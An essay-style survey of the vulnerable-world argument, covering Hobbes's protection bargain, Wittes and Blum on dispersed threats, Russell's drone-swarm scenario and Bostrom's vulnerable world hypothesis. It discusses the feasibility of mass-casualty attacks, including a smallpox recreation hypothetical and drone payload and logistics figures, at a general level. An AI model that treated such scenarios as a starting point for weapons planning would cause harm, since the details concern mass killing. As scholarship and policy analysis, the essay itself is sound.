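# The vulnerable-world argument: whether states can protect their citizens once destructive technology is widely available

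## What states promise their citizens, and what that promise depends on

The vulnerable-world argument, in political theory and security studies, concerns what happens to states and the people who live in them once very destructive technology is widely available. For most of modern history, killing thousands of people or crippling a country took a state, or at least a large organisation. Advances in biology, computing and robotics may give that power to individuals and small groups, who could use it from a distance and perhaps anonymously. According to the argument, states as now organised could not reliably stop them.

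The argument has a moderate form and a strong one. The legal scholars Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum make the moderate form in *The Future of Violence* (2015), where they hold that governments will lose their legitimacy if they can no longer protect people from harm. In the strong form, the philosopher Nick Bostrom hypothesises in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Both forms assume a nearly four-century-old account of what a state is for.

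### Obedience in exchange for protection

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes lived through the political collapse that led to the English Civil War. To show why people should accept government, he argued that life without it would be a war of all against all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* reconstructs it, his argument needs only fairly modest assumptions. People are similar enough in body and mind that nobody is invulnerable. Most of them badly want to stay alive, care about others only to a limited extent, and favour their own side in a dispute. With no common authority to settle quarrels, each has reason to fear attack and may sensibly strike first. A minority who enjoy dominating others give everyone else a further reason to do so.

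In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes a bargain in which people agree with one another to give up most of their freedom to use force and to obey a common authority, which then protects them. They accept the restraint out of "the foresight of their own preservation, and of a more contented life". The authority must be able to compel obedience because, in a modernised version of the text, "covenants without the sword are merely words".

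Under this bargain, subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. Hobbes wrote that "The end of Obedience is Protection", where "end" means purpose. When protection fails, people fall back on their right to defend themselves, which no agreement could take from them, and they give their obedience to whatever does keep them safe, whether that is their own sword or somebody else's.

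Hobbes seems to let each subject decide whether the state has failed to protect him. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary critic, called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism". If everyone may judge for himself whether the state protects him well enough, it is not clear that anyone has really left the state of nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as still open. The dispute matters here because protection has never been complete. Blum's essay *Invisible Threats* (2012) put gun killings in the United States at between 10,000 and 20,000 a year, in a country with roughly 90 guns for every 100 people. Hardly anyone concludes from those figures that Americans no longer owe their government obedience, so people accept a good deal of failure from the state, though nobody has settled how much is too much.

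In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its characteristic means rather than its purposes. A state is a body of people that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory. Other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits. A state can meet this definition despite a good deal of private violence, because murderers have no right to use force and the state can usually enforce that judgement. The monopoly applies only within the state's own territory.

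A state can keep its monopoly on force and still protect people badly. Weber would still call it a state as long as its claim to that monopoly succeeds, but Hobbes thought its subjects would no longer owe it anything. Wittes and Blum worry that a government might end up in this position, keeping its courts, army and tax offices but losing the reason people had for obeying it.

### Four conditions of protection

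A relatively small number of police officers, soldiers and officials can protect millions of people because four conditions have held. Arms control relies on few actors being able to do mass harm, and borders rely on attackers having to come near their victims. Police work relies on investigators being able to identify attackers, and deterrence relies on most attackers fearing punishment.

Private actors have rarely caused mass harm, partly because the means are so hard to produce. A nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) observed that biological and chemical weapons programmes also tended to require large-scale activity. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no non-state actor has ever had one. Bostrom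 partly credits treaties, but also thinks the world was lucky that the bomb turned out to be hard to build. Arms control works best where inspectors can watch a few scarce materials and a few large plants. It has a much poorer record where weapons can be made from ordinary goods, and Blum describes protecting a government monopoly over explosives, guns or computer technology as close to impossible.

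People have killed on a vast scale with simple tools. In Rwanda in 1994, attackers armed mostly with machetes killed some 800,000 people in about 100 days. But that took a great many attackers, with support from officials. The vulnerable-world argument adds the possibility that a handful of people could do comparable harm.

Distance has protected citizens too. Aircraft and long-range missiles have been so expensive that mainly developed states have had them, while most armed groups have had only mortars and shorter-range rockets. Anyone else who wanted to attack a country generally had to enter it or already live there. Officials can check people and goods at a border, and the same police can reach everyone inside it. Blum grants that terrorists can fly an airliner into a building, but doing so repeatedly, and from outside the country, is hard. If people abroad could strike as easily as people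 at home, she argues, state boundaries would no longer be good lines of defence.

Police mostly arrive after a crime, which is tolerable if they can then find out who committed it. Security specialists call this attribution, which means identifying an attacker confidently enough to punish or retaliate. Blum compares an attack without attribution to a natural disaster, because people can prepare for it and recover from it but have no one to punish or retaliate against. Attribution has often been slow. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", bombed targets in the United States for 17 years, and Joy, who feared he might be the next target, counts three dead and many wounded. A country can tolerate a manhunt that long when the bomber kills three people, but it could not if each bomb killed thousands.

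States also rely on fear of punishment, which means prison at home and retaliation between states. Michael Ignatieff, a historian and political theorist, credits deterrence between states with important successes since 1945, such as the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since August of that year. In *Liberty and Armageddon*, a chapter of his 2004 book *The Lesser Evil*, he asks which terrorists deterrence could still restrain. Movements fighting for a people's independence have something to lose, because reprisals would hurt that people. Loners have no such constituency, though many want fame and would like to survive to enjoy it. No threat can deter a loner who wants to destroy everyone, himself included. In Ignatieff's view, threats could not deter al-Qaeda either, because it did not depend on any one population that an enemy could punish.

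The four conditions support one another. Blum cites research suggesting that the fear of getting caught deters would-be offenders more than the penalty, so punishment deters much less when offenders can't be identified. Attackers are easier to identify if they had to be at the scene, among witnesses and cameras, and easier still if only a few laboratories could have made the weapon. Weakening one condition can therefore weaken others, but a strong condition can also make up for a weak one. For example, a widely available weapon is less dangerous if the police nearly always catch the people who use it. Blum concedes a similar point about miniature armed drones, her main example, writing that they need be no more threatening than handguns if defences develop at the same pace.

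The state's promise is hardest to keep when all four conditions weaken at once. Many people could then do great harm from anywhere, anonymously and with little to fear. In Hobbes's account, people whom the sovereign no longer protects may rely on their own strength or turn to a stronger protector. Blum expects some of both, with citizens buying or organising their own defence while also calling on the state to watch everyone more closely.

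### Where the idea came from

The fear that states can no longer protect people from new weapons is older than biotechnology. In the 1950s the political scientist John Herz doubted whether the sovereign state could still serve as the basic unit of protection during an unabated arms race between rival states. A decade later, in *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) took back some of his earlier ideas. The danger he had in mind came chiefly from other states, which have cities and governments to lose. Still, his change of mind is a reason to be cautious about declaring the state obsolete, and Blum herself remarks that earlier predictions of the end of sovereignty all proved premature.

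Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the version of the argument about individuals its best-known early statement in *Wired* in April 2000. He wrote about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. The weapons of the twentieth century had needed rare materials, protected information or large facilities. Joy argued that the new technologies would need only knowledge, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to describe the danger. He thought the danger was greater because organisms and machines that copy themselves can spread, while a bomb goes off only once. He was also concerned that companies were developing these technologies for profit, unlike the older weapons, which government laboratories had developed.

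Joy got some of his timing wrong. He thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines able to build almost any product cheaply, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. His warning about biology has held up better. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Joy's passage at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He judged that progress in molecular biology had significantly lowered the barrier to making biological weapons, although the work still took enormous expertise. He fears that AI will supply that expertise.

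Three years after Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees brought the subject to a wider public with his book *Our Final Century?*. *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), an article published shortly before the book, described two futures. In the first, millions of people each have a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, and one person's irrational act, or even mistake, "could do us all in". Rees suspected that the world might never reach this point, because so unstable a situation would collapse first, like a house of cards built too high. In the second future, which would arrive long before the first, millions of people can cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day, with no organised network behind them. Humanity survives, but people learn that such attacks will keep happening and that nobody can prevent them. Rees feared that society would corrode and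 regress as a result.

Later writers have returned to both. Nathan Myhrvold (2013), formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, warned that private parties might gain weapons at least as destructive as any nation-state's. The philosopher Phil Torres tied the danger back to Hobbes in Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019): if anyone anywhere can attack anyone anywhere else, states can no longer act as referee. The term "omniviolence" comes from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and described the change as already under way. It says the American founders could count on costly weapons, centralised destructive power, and police and soldiers able to deter or punish most offenders, and that this order "is collapsing". The piece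 gives examples of this but no measurements.

### Losing protection and losing civilisation

Rees's two futures correspond to the moderate and the strong claim, which depend on different facts. On the moderate claim, citizens lose the protection they gave their obedience for, and ordinary motives such as greed, revenge or politics are enough to cause this. Wittes and Blum discuss a case, retold by Nautilus, in which a man in California tricked women and teenage girls into installing software that let him spy on them, then blackmailed them. The FBI caught him and he went to prison for six years. Had he worked from a country without the will or the means to pursue him, he might well have gone free. That would have been a failure of protection, though not a threat to civilisation. Enough such failures, or a smaller number of deadlier ones, would make the moderate claim true.

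The strong claim requires much more, starting with an event that would devastate civilization. Bostrom defines this as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, which today would be more than a billion, or a comparably severe and lasting economic collapse. When the danger comes from individuals, someone must also be willing to cause such an event even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable in this way, and adds that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is not.

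Bostrom at least gives his threshold as a number, but the moderate claim has no numerical threshold. This reopens the old dispute over who judges the sovereign's performance, because some citizens may think a government is failing them while others find it adequate.

Evidence against one claim does not necessarily refute the other. If biologists established that no engineered disease could ever kill more than a small fraction of humanity, the strong claim would lose one of its main supports. But a government would still be unable to keep its promise to protect its citizens if the country suffered several untraceable attacks a year, each killing thousands. If police forces instead learned to deal with armed drones and foreign blackmailers, and everyday life stayed about as safe as it is now, that would be strong evidence against the moderate claim but much weaker evidence against the strong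 one, because a single successful attack would be enough to make the strong claim true.

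## The case that dispersed weapons undermine state protection

Blum opens *Invisible Threats* with someone finding a spider in the shower. It may be an ordinary spider, a $49.95 toy that a neighbour is using to spy on the household, or a small robot that a business rival bought from a bankrupt military contractor. The robot takes blood from the victim's leg, and the rival's phone compares the sample with a commercial DNA database. Once the match is confirmed, the robot injects an undetectable poison, crawls out under the bedroom door and destroys itself. The rival is on holiday in Provence throughout, and the police will never find a trace of the robot or the poison.

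The robot spider in Blum's example did not exist in 2012, but she cited estimates, which she called uncertain, that insect-sized drones would be in use by 2030. Engineers could already make very small machines fly, but not for long or with much of a load. Blum chose the spider because almost anyone might own one (proliferation), use it from another country (remoteness) and escape blame (concealment). Older weapons have these features to some degree, but she thinks new technology strengthens and combines them.

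In her account, a threat requires both the ability and the wish to do harm. She argues that the same features could increase both, though she applies this only to people who already have some reason to hurt others.

### Proliferation, remoteness and concealment

When weapons proliferate, the ability to do great harm is no longer limited to a few actors. Blum assumes that robots will spread until nearly everyone can get one, legally or otherwise, because military and civilian robotics overlap so much. The company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner also supplied the US military. A drone-control program that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with Boeing for military use was widely available within months. Hobbyist websites already explained how to build a drone, and she expected instructions for arming one to appear too, as they had for roadside bombs. By the time she wrote,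 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had used drones supplied by Iran, and prosecutors had charged a Massachusetts man with plotting to fly drones full of explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol.

Governments can usually monitor, bargain with and deter other governments. This is much harder with millions of individuals, some of whom live in countries with barely functioning police. Blum also expects easier access to tempt more people. She points to "patriotic hackers", private citizens who attack the computers of their government's supposed enemies, and imagines people attacking those enemies with armed robots. She suggests that an easier way to kill might also move some people in private quarrels from thinking about murder to committing it. She doesn't estimate how many, and admits she cannot explain why chemical and biological attacks have been so rare.

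Borders are less useful against attackers who can strike from far away. Blum grants that killing from a distance is very old, and sees the Predator drone as a continuation of the crossbow and the F-16. But she expects that ordinary citizens, without the money or organisation of an air force, will eventually be able to hit targets thousands of miles away repeatedly. A robot spider can't cross an ocean by itself, but a larger aircraft could carry it.

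Distance may also make people more willing to attack. Governments face less opposition at home to a war that puts none of their own soldiers at risk. Blum suspects that having to see, hear and feel a victim nearby is part of what stops individuals from killing. The evidence she cites from military drone crews is mixed. Some observers feared that operators would come to treat killing as a video game, while others reported that operators suffered more post-traumatic stress than soldiers on the battlefield. Private attackers would lack the training and supervision that armies can give their operators.

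Most deterrence depends on identifying the attacker, which concealment prevents. Blum illustrates this with the ring of Gyges from Plato's *Republic*, which makes a shepherd invisible and lets him seduce the queen, murder the king and take the throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, thinks people behave justly only because they fear punishment. Blum attributes this view to Plato, although Socrates argues against it in the dialogue. Her argument only needs Glaucon to be right about some people. She notes that 1 per cent of a world population of 7 billion is 70 million. Her percentage is an illustration, not an estimate, but even one person in 100,000 would be 70,000 people.

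Fear of exposure also affects states. Cameras in Dubai recorded almost all of an operation in which the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, killed a Hamas leader, and Blum thinks this probably changed how such operations were planned afterwards. A robot that left no trace would remove that worry. If the death looked natural, the police might not know to look for a killer.

Much of the argument depends on the attacker remaining unidentified. If the police could trace a robotic spider to its owner, it would be little different from a gun, unless the owner lived in a country unwilling to arrest him.

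### Crime or war, home or abroad

Blum argues that when individuals have powerful, remote and untraceable weapons, it becomes harder to apply three distinctions that states use in responding to violence. Police and courts deal with crime, while armies deal with war. A government has full authority inside its own territory but needs a special justification to use force outside it. It is also responsible for what its own agents do, but much less so for what private citizens do.

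Lawyers have traditionally told crime from war by looking at who used violence, why, and how much damage it did. These tests usually gave the same answer, because only governments and organised armed groups could do damage on the scale of a war. They can give different answers if one person can do that much damage alone. In their 2015 book, Wittes and Blum discuss OxOmar, a hacker who said he was Saudi, attacked thousands of Israelis online and pledged to destroy Israel. In her review for American University, Kathryn Urban asks whether a government should treat him as a war criminal, a terrorist or an ordinary criminal hacker. The answer matters because an army may kill an enemy fighter without a trial, while the police have to arrest a suspect and prove his guilt.

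The line between domestic and foreign also loses much of its purpose, because officials can no longer judge from a person's location or nationality whether he is dangerous. The line between public and private is hard to draw when nobody can establish who sent an attacker. A government can pass off its own attackers as independent, and an independent attacker can get his government blamed. Blum warns that retaliating without knowing who was responsible will miss many of the guilty and hit many innocent people. These problems lead her to favour some form of global policing.

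Blurred categories alone don't show that states have stopped protecting people. Blum notes that transnational terrorism had already strained these categories, and that governments treat terrorists as criminals for some purposes and combatants for others. States have carried on with this arrangement, though it is untidy and contested.

### Many-to-many threats

In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum extend the argument from robots to networked computers and biotechnology. When the book came out, they summed up its subject as how to govern a world "in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". Computers already come fairly close to this. Richard Austin explains in his review of the book that writing malicious software takes only ordinary programming tools, and that attackers can launch it from anywhere and are often hard to identify. Wittes and Blum think biotechnology and drones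 are moving towards the same situation.

Their biological example is an anarchist graduate student who recreates the smallpox virus with ordinary laboratory tools. He uses published research to make it deadlier, infects himself and walks around an airport. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay adapted from the book, Wittes and Blum wrote that neither this scenario nor the robot spider was especially improbable or futuristic. They cited a 2006 statement by a US government advisory board that the technology for synthesising DNA was "readily accessible". That statement supports only part of the scenario, because synthesising DNA is only one step in making a working virus.

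The book also argues that people have become easier to attack because they depend on systems that other people run. Strangers store their personal data, and if driverless cars replace ordinary ones, someone could tamper with the software and cause thousands of crashes. Defence has also shifted to private companies, because they own much of the infrastructure that a government would have to protect. Credit card companies watch for fraud, and one firm sells sensors that recognise the sound of a gunshot. In an interview with Harvard Law School, Blum said that every person is now "naked, vulnerable, menacing, and essential". Someone with a badly secured computer, for example, may lose her savings to one criminal while another uses her machine to attack a hospital. She can make both crimes harder by installing an update.

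Wittes and Blum therefore write of many-to-many threats and many-to-many defences. This complicates Hobbes's bargain with a single protector, because if people get much of their protection from banks, software companies and one another, it is less clear what they owe the state. Wittes and Blum ask whether the state will end up "toothless in a sea of super-empowered smaller fishes", but they expect it to remain a primary provider of security, with wider powers of surveillance that they think can support liberty. Their version of the moderate claim is more a warning to governments that fail to adapt than a prediction that the state will disappear.

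### Omniviolence

Deudney's "omniviolence" is a condition in which people can attack anyone, anywhere, on a large scale. According to Nautilus, it is accompanied by a fall in the ratio of killers to killed (the K/K ratio). Kaczynski killed three people, a ratio of one to three. On September 11, 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, a ratio of about one to 157. A lower ratio makes police work harder because fewer attackers can kill the same number of people, and a smaller conspiracy has fewer members who might make a mistake or inform on the others.

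Deudney (2016), who came to the subject through nuclear weapons, argued in the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* that states' usual way of protecting people worked while violence was scarce and slow. Nuclear weapons made violence plentiful and fast. He added that actors are increasingly able to destroy one another but less able to conquer one another. This weakens the Hobbesian hope that people whose sovereign fails them will find a stronger one. In the past, states often formed when one group defeated its rivals and imposed order on them. If every rival can do unacceptable damage, such victories may become impossible.

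*Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) surveys arguments for abolishing nuclear weapons. One is the danger of what Deudney calls leakage, in which states might lose control of the weapons to cults, criminal gangs, revolutionary movements or coup plotters. He also describes a "collapse of distance" that has made the planet resemble a village, where nobody would accept a neighbour with a howitzer in the back yard. He worries more than Blum about what states themselves might do, since they built the nuclear arsenals and still control them. Omniviolence is still only a possibility, at least for nuclear weapons.

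### Three people and ten million drones

In the Nautilus article, Phil Torres illustrates the falling ratio with a scenario from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell had described it to the journalist Sarah Topol for *Attack of the Killer Robots* (2016), a BuzzFeed article about the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. A quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, is about an inch across and carries a gram or two of explosive, shaped to focus the blast on one point. One gram can pierce nine millimetres of steel, so it could presumably pierce a skull. The attackers load the software with thousands of photographs of the kinds of targets they want to hit.

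About three million of these drones fit in a large lorry trailer, so three lorries could take roughly nine million to New York, which Russell rounds up to ten million. He supposes that 5 or 10 per cent find a target, killing 500,000 to a million people. Torres uses the higher figure and counts three people to write the program and launch the drones, a ratio of three attackers to a million deaths. Russell contrasts the drones with guns, because a million guns are of little use without a million people to fire them.

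The ratio leaves out the people who made the drones, although the scenario depends heavily on them. Russell assumes that manufacturers will one day sell such weapons by the million, much as they sell guns now. If the three attackers had to fit the explosives themselves, they would need about a year, even if each fitted one every ten seconds without stopping to sleep. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that the technology for a working prototype already existed and that the barrier was mass production. No spy agency could stop everyone from making small numbers of drones, but he argued that a treaty with inspections could stop countries and companies from openly producing swarms. With 10,000 drones and the same 10 per cent success rate, the attackers would still kill about 1,000 people, but if Russell is right about production, states could prevent the much larger attack by controlling factories.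 Russell wants states to use their power to prevent the scenario that leads Torres to ask whether the state system will become obsolete.

The three attackers also have to drive their cargo to the city, which gives the police some chance of stopping them, and an order for millions of armed drones would be hard to hide. A commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that drones this small cannot fly far, so a few containers could threaten only a limited area. The scenario therefore shows what proliferation might do, but it lacks some of the remoteness and concealment that make Blum's spider so difficult to deal with.

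It also assumes that defences are weak. If ten million drones did reach the city, good defences might not be enough, because 10,000 people would die even if only one drone in a thousand found a target. But the defence analyst Paul Scharre doubts that an attack would get that far. He was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film that Russell helped to make, in which terrorists get hold of similar drones. In IEEE Spectrum (2017), he called the film "very much science fiction". According to Mind Matters (2018), he objected that it assumes governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction and fail to keep them from terrorists, that terrorists could organise huge coordinated attacks, and that no effective defence would exist. The computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver was more worried, and wanted governments to pay for research immediately so that they could produce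 anti-drone systems quickly when needed.

Russell was more cautious about the numbers in a later article in *Issues in Science and Technology* (Russell, 2022). He described a weapon smaller than a tin of shoe polish, with three grams of explosive, and imagined a million of them in a standard shipping container. He called this a "speculative scenario". He also worried that attackers could choose their victims by age, sex or ethnicity, and could go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

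The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate that carries three pounds of explosive, is a real example of the underlying technology. According to a 2021 UN report, Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without direct human control, although the country was under a complete UN arms embargo. The episode is evidence that governments cannot reliably keep such weapons out of a war zone, but it is much weaker evidence that three private individuals could obtain millions of them.

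### Early objections

Blum concedes that her essay gives a "somewhat myopic" picture because it concentrates on attack and largely leaves defence aside. People have often expected disaster from new weapons, she writes, and governments have sometimes tried to ban them early, as with an 1899 treaty against air warfare from balloons. She still focuses on attack because it has usually outpaced defence, at least for a time. She also doubts that individuals with personal weapons would deter one another as nuclear states seem to have done. The history she cites supports expecting a dangerous period of unknown length, but it does not show that states would permanently lose the ability to protect people.

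Some reviewers thought that Wittes and Blum relied too much on frightening hypotheticals. In one passage, Wittes and Blum ask readers to imagine billions of people carrying nuclear weapons in their pockets. Reason's review *Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket...* called the exercise "bonkers" and accused the book of fear-mongering. The thought experiment helps explain why a state could not govern such a world, but it gives no reason to think that the world is heading there.

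Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, made a more detailed case in his review of Wittes and Blum. He begins with a 2015 headline about a drone that hit two people at a parade in Massachusetts. Its owner had lost control of it, one man had a nick on his neck, and the owner was very apologetic. Harper accepts that some people will use new technology to do evil, but he denies that more power to do evil automatically leads to more evil, or that defences will fail to keep up. He writes that "most people are nice" and have plenty of incentives to stay that way.

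The fact that most people are nice does not answer Blum if a few people are enough to cause the harm. It matters more for defence, because the majority will have the new technology too, and Wittes and Blum themselves argue that the capacity to defend is spreading. Whether many defenders can stop one attacker depends on the technology. Banks can refund victims of fraud, and engineers can repair a software flaw after the first attack, but a contagious disease might kill a great many people before anyone could respond. Harper concedes that virology may be an exception for this reason, although he points to controls on essential tools and surveillance of people working in the field. He would have preferred separate studies of particular technologies. His criticism identifies a weakness in the book's method, because the frequency of computer crime is weak evidence of how often people could or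 would carry out biological attacks.

Other reviewers largely accepted the diagnosis but doubted the remedies. Urban wanted more about what armed forces and government agencies could do, and less reliance on legislation. Cameron Pringle, a US Air Force officer, wrote in a review of Wittes and Blum that they placed "undue faith in international law and norms". Torres (2019), who shares their fears, considers in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* the proposal that states should watch their citizens more closely to counter the spread of offensive weapons. Torres argues that this spread also undermines states' capacity to enforce the law, so a government that badly needs the extra surveillance may be too weak to act on what it finds.

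## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Wittes and Blum worry that governments will lose the ability to protect people, whereas Bostrom asks whether some invention could devastate civilisation even if governments went on working as well as they do now. He notes that even well-run states don't prevent all murders, and civilisation might not survive the same rate of failure if each murderer could destroy a city.

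Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent what they have learned. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. The closest historical parallel he finds is the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and conquer, which devastated peoples in the Americas and Australia who had not invented them.

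In the simple version of the metaphor, a society cannot predict the colour of any ball, so it can only keep drawing or stop. Bostrom admits that real research is more predictable than this. He suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour, and that strings join some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. A society could then leave the balls that seem dangerous for later and draw protective ones first. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them.

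### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main thought experiment starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction along the way. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had also discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

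Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists were bound to think of it too. Few would have stopped publishing if he had asked them to without explaining why, and explaining why would have spread the secret. The real Szilard faced a milder form of this dilemma when he asked colleagues to hold back their work on fission. Some agreed, while others objected to any secrecy in science.

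Secrets also get harder to keep as more people learn them. Bostrom points out that any one of these people could reveal the secret, so the chance of a leak approaches certainty as their number grows. If 100 physicists each had an independent 2 per cent chance of giving the secret away, the chance of a leak would be about 87 per cent. Foreign scientists could also make the discovery for themselves. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but Bostrom writes that without their help the Soviet Union would have built its bomb only a year or two later.

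In the story, Szilard and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban without revealing the secret, so the physicists it has shut out speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly. After the first few cities are destroyed, the government tries to confiscate glass, batteries and magnets. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, while the police raid homes and execute anyone they find with the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build more. If civilisation recovered, people would remember the method or rediscover it.

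Nuclear weapons turned out to need material that is very hard to make, but nobody could have known that in advance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that their expense does not come from the energy they release, since the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire, and the idea of one consuming the whole planet would seem absurd to them until they knew enough chemistry to start it. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this planet, and neither example is evidence that Earth holds a similar surprise. But both suggest that people's current failure to think of an easy way to destroy civilisation is little evidence that none exists.

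### The definition

The formal hypothesis is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses that last phrase for a world order with three features, all of which the present world has:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
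- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, for example to gain money, power or comfort. A few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual.

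Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers a lack of control over individuals.

A vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed, because civilisation could still save itself by leaving the default condition. In the easy-nukes story, the vulnerability begins when Szilard makes his discovery, and it would end if someone invented an affordable defence or if people lost the ability to make the bombs. The hypothesis has no date attached, so it could be true even if the first black ball were centuries away.

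Bostrom set his threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. This is well short of extinction, but he meant it to be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change. It far exceeds anything in modern experience. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the world's people. In the Great Depression, world output fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

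Other parts of the definition are less exact, since Bostrom gives no numbers for "extremely likely" or "sufficiently". Suppose a dangerous technology appeared and the world survived it with better vaccines and stricter laboratory rules. One person might conclude that the hypothesis was false, and another that the world had sufficiently left the default condition. Bostrom's informal version helps settle the disagreement, because he says there that survival would take "historically unprecedented" policing or governance. Survival through ordinary improvements would therefore count against the hypothesis.

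The hypothesis is also hard to test because it covers every technology that people might ever invent. Nielsen notes that even if a cheap invention wiped out humanity, that would not prove the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He proposes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He sees a continuum between the two and complains that many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it. He adds that the danger of any technology depends partly on its setting. Fire, for example, is much less of a threat to a city that has fire engines, building codes and materials that don't burn easily.

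### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and dispersed threats fall under Type-1. The world has a Type-1 vulnerability if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilisation.

The more destructive a single attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom shows this with two cases that differ only in the weapon. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. Most cities would probably survive, although well-funded groups such as al-Qaeda or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, would be much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill needs a year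 to produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

Easy nukes are at the other end of the scale. Someone who could make a hydrogen bomb at home couldn't destroy civilisation alone, because they would have to build hundreds of bombs and get them into hundreds of cities without being caught. But hundreds of people could each destroy one city without coordinating or even sharing a motive. The motives Bostrom lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He also expects the first attack to give many more people the idea.

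In a population of 8 billion, Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. Reaching it would take about 1,200 successful attacks if each killed a million people, 12 if each killed 100 million, and two if each killed a billion.

The remaining types don't depend on small attackers. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to, for example because a nuclear power could survive a war only by striking first. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, for example by burning fossil fuels, and the combined damage is devastating. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology has a hidden danger that leads well-meaning people to devastate civilisation by accident. The physicists behind the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a smaller mistake of this sort when they expected a blast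 of 6 megatons and got 15, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*.

### How few attackers would be enough

Bostrom thinks that the danger from easy nukes "almost follows from the law of large numbers", given some small chance that any randomly chosen person would want to use one. He doesn't write the reasoning out as a formula, but it amounts to a multiplication:

expected successes = population × share able × share willing × chance of success

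If one in a thousand of the world's 8 billion people could carry out a devastating attack, 8 million people would have that ability. If one in a million of them were willing, there would be eight attackers. If each had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes would be 0.8. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur, gives the chance of at least one success as 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55 per cent.

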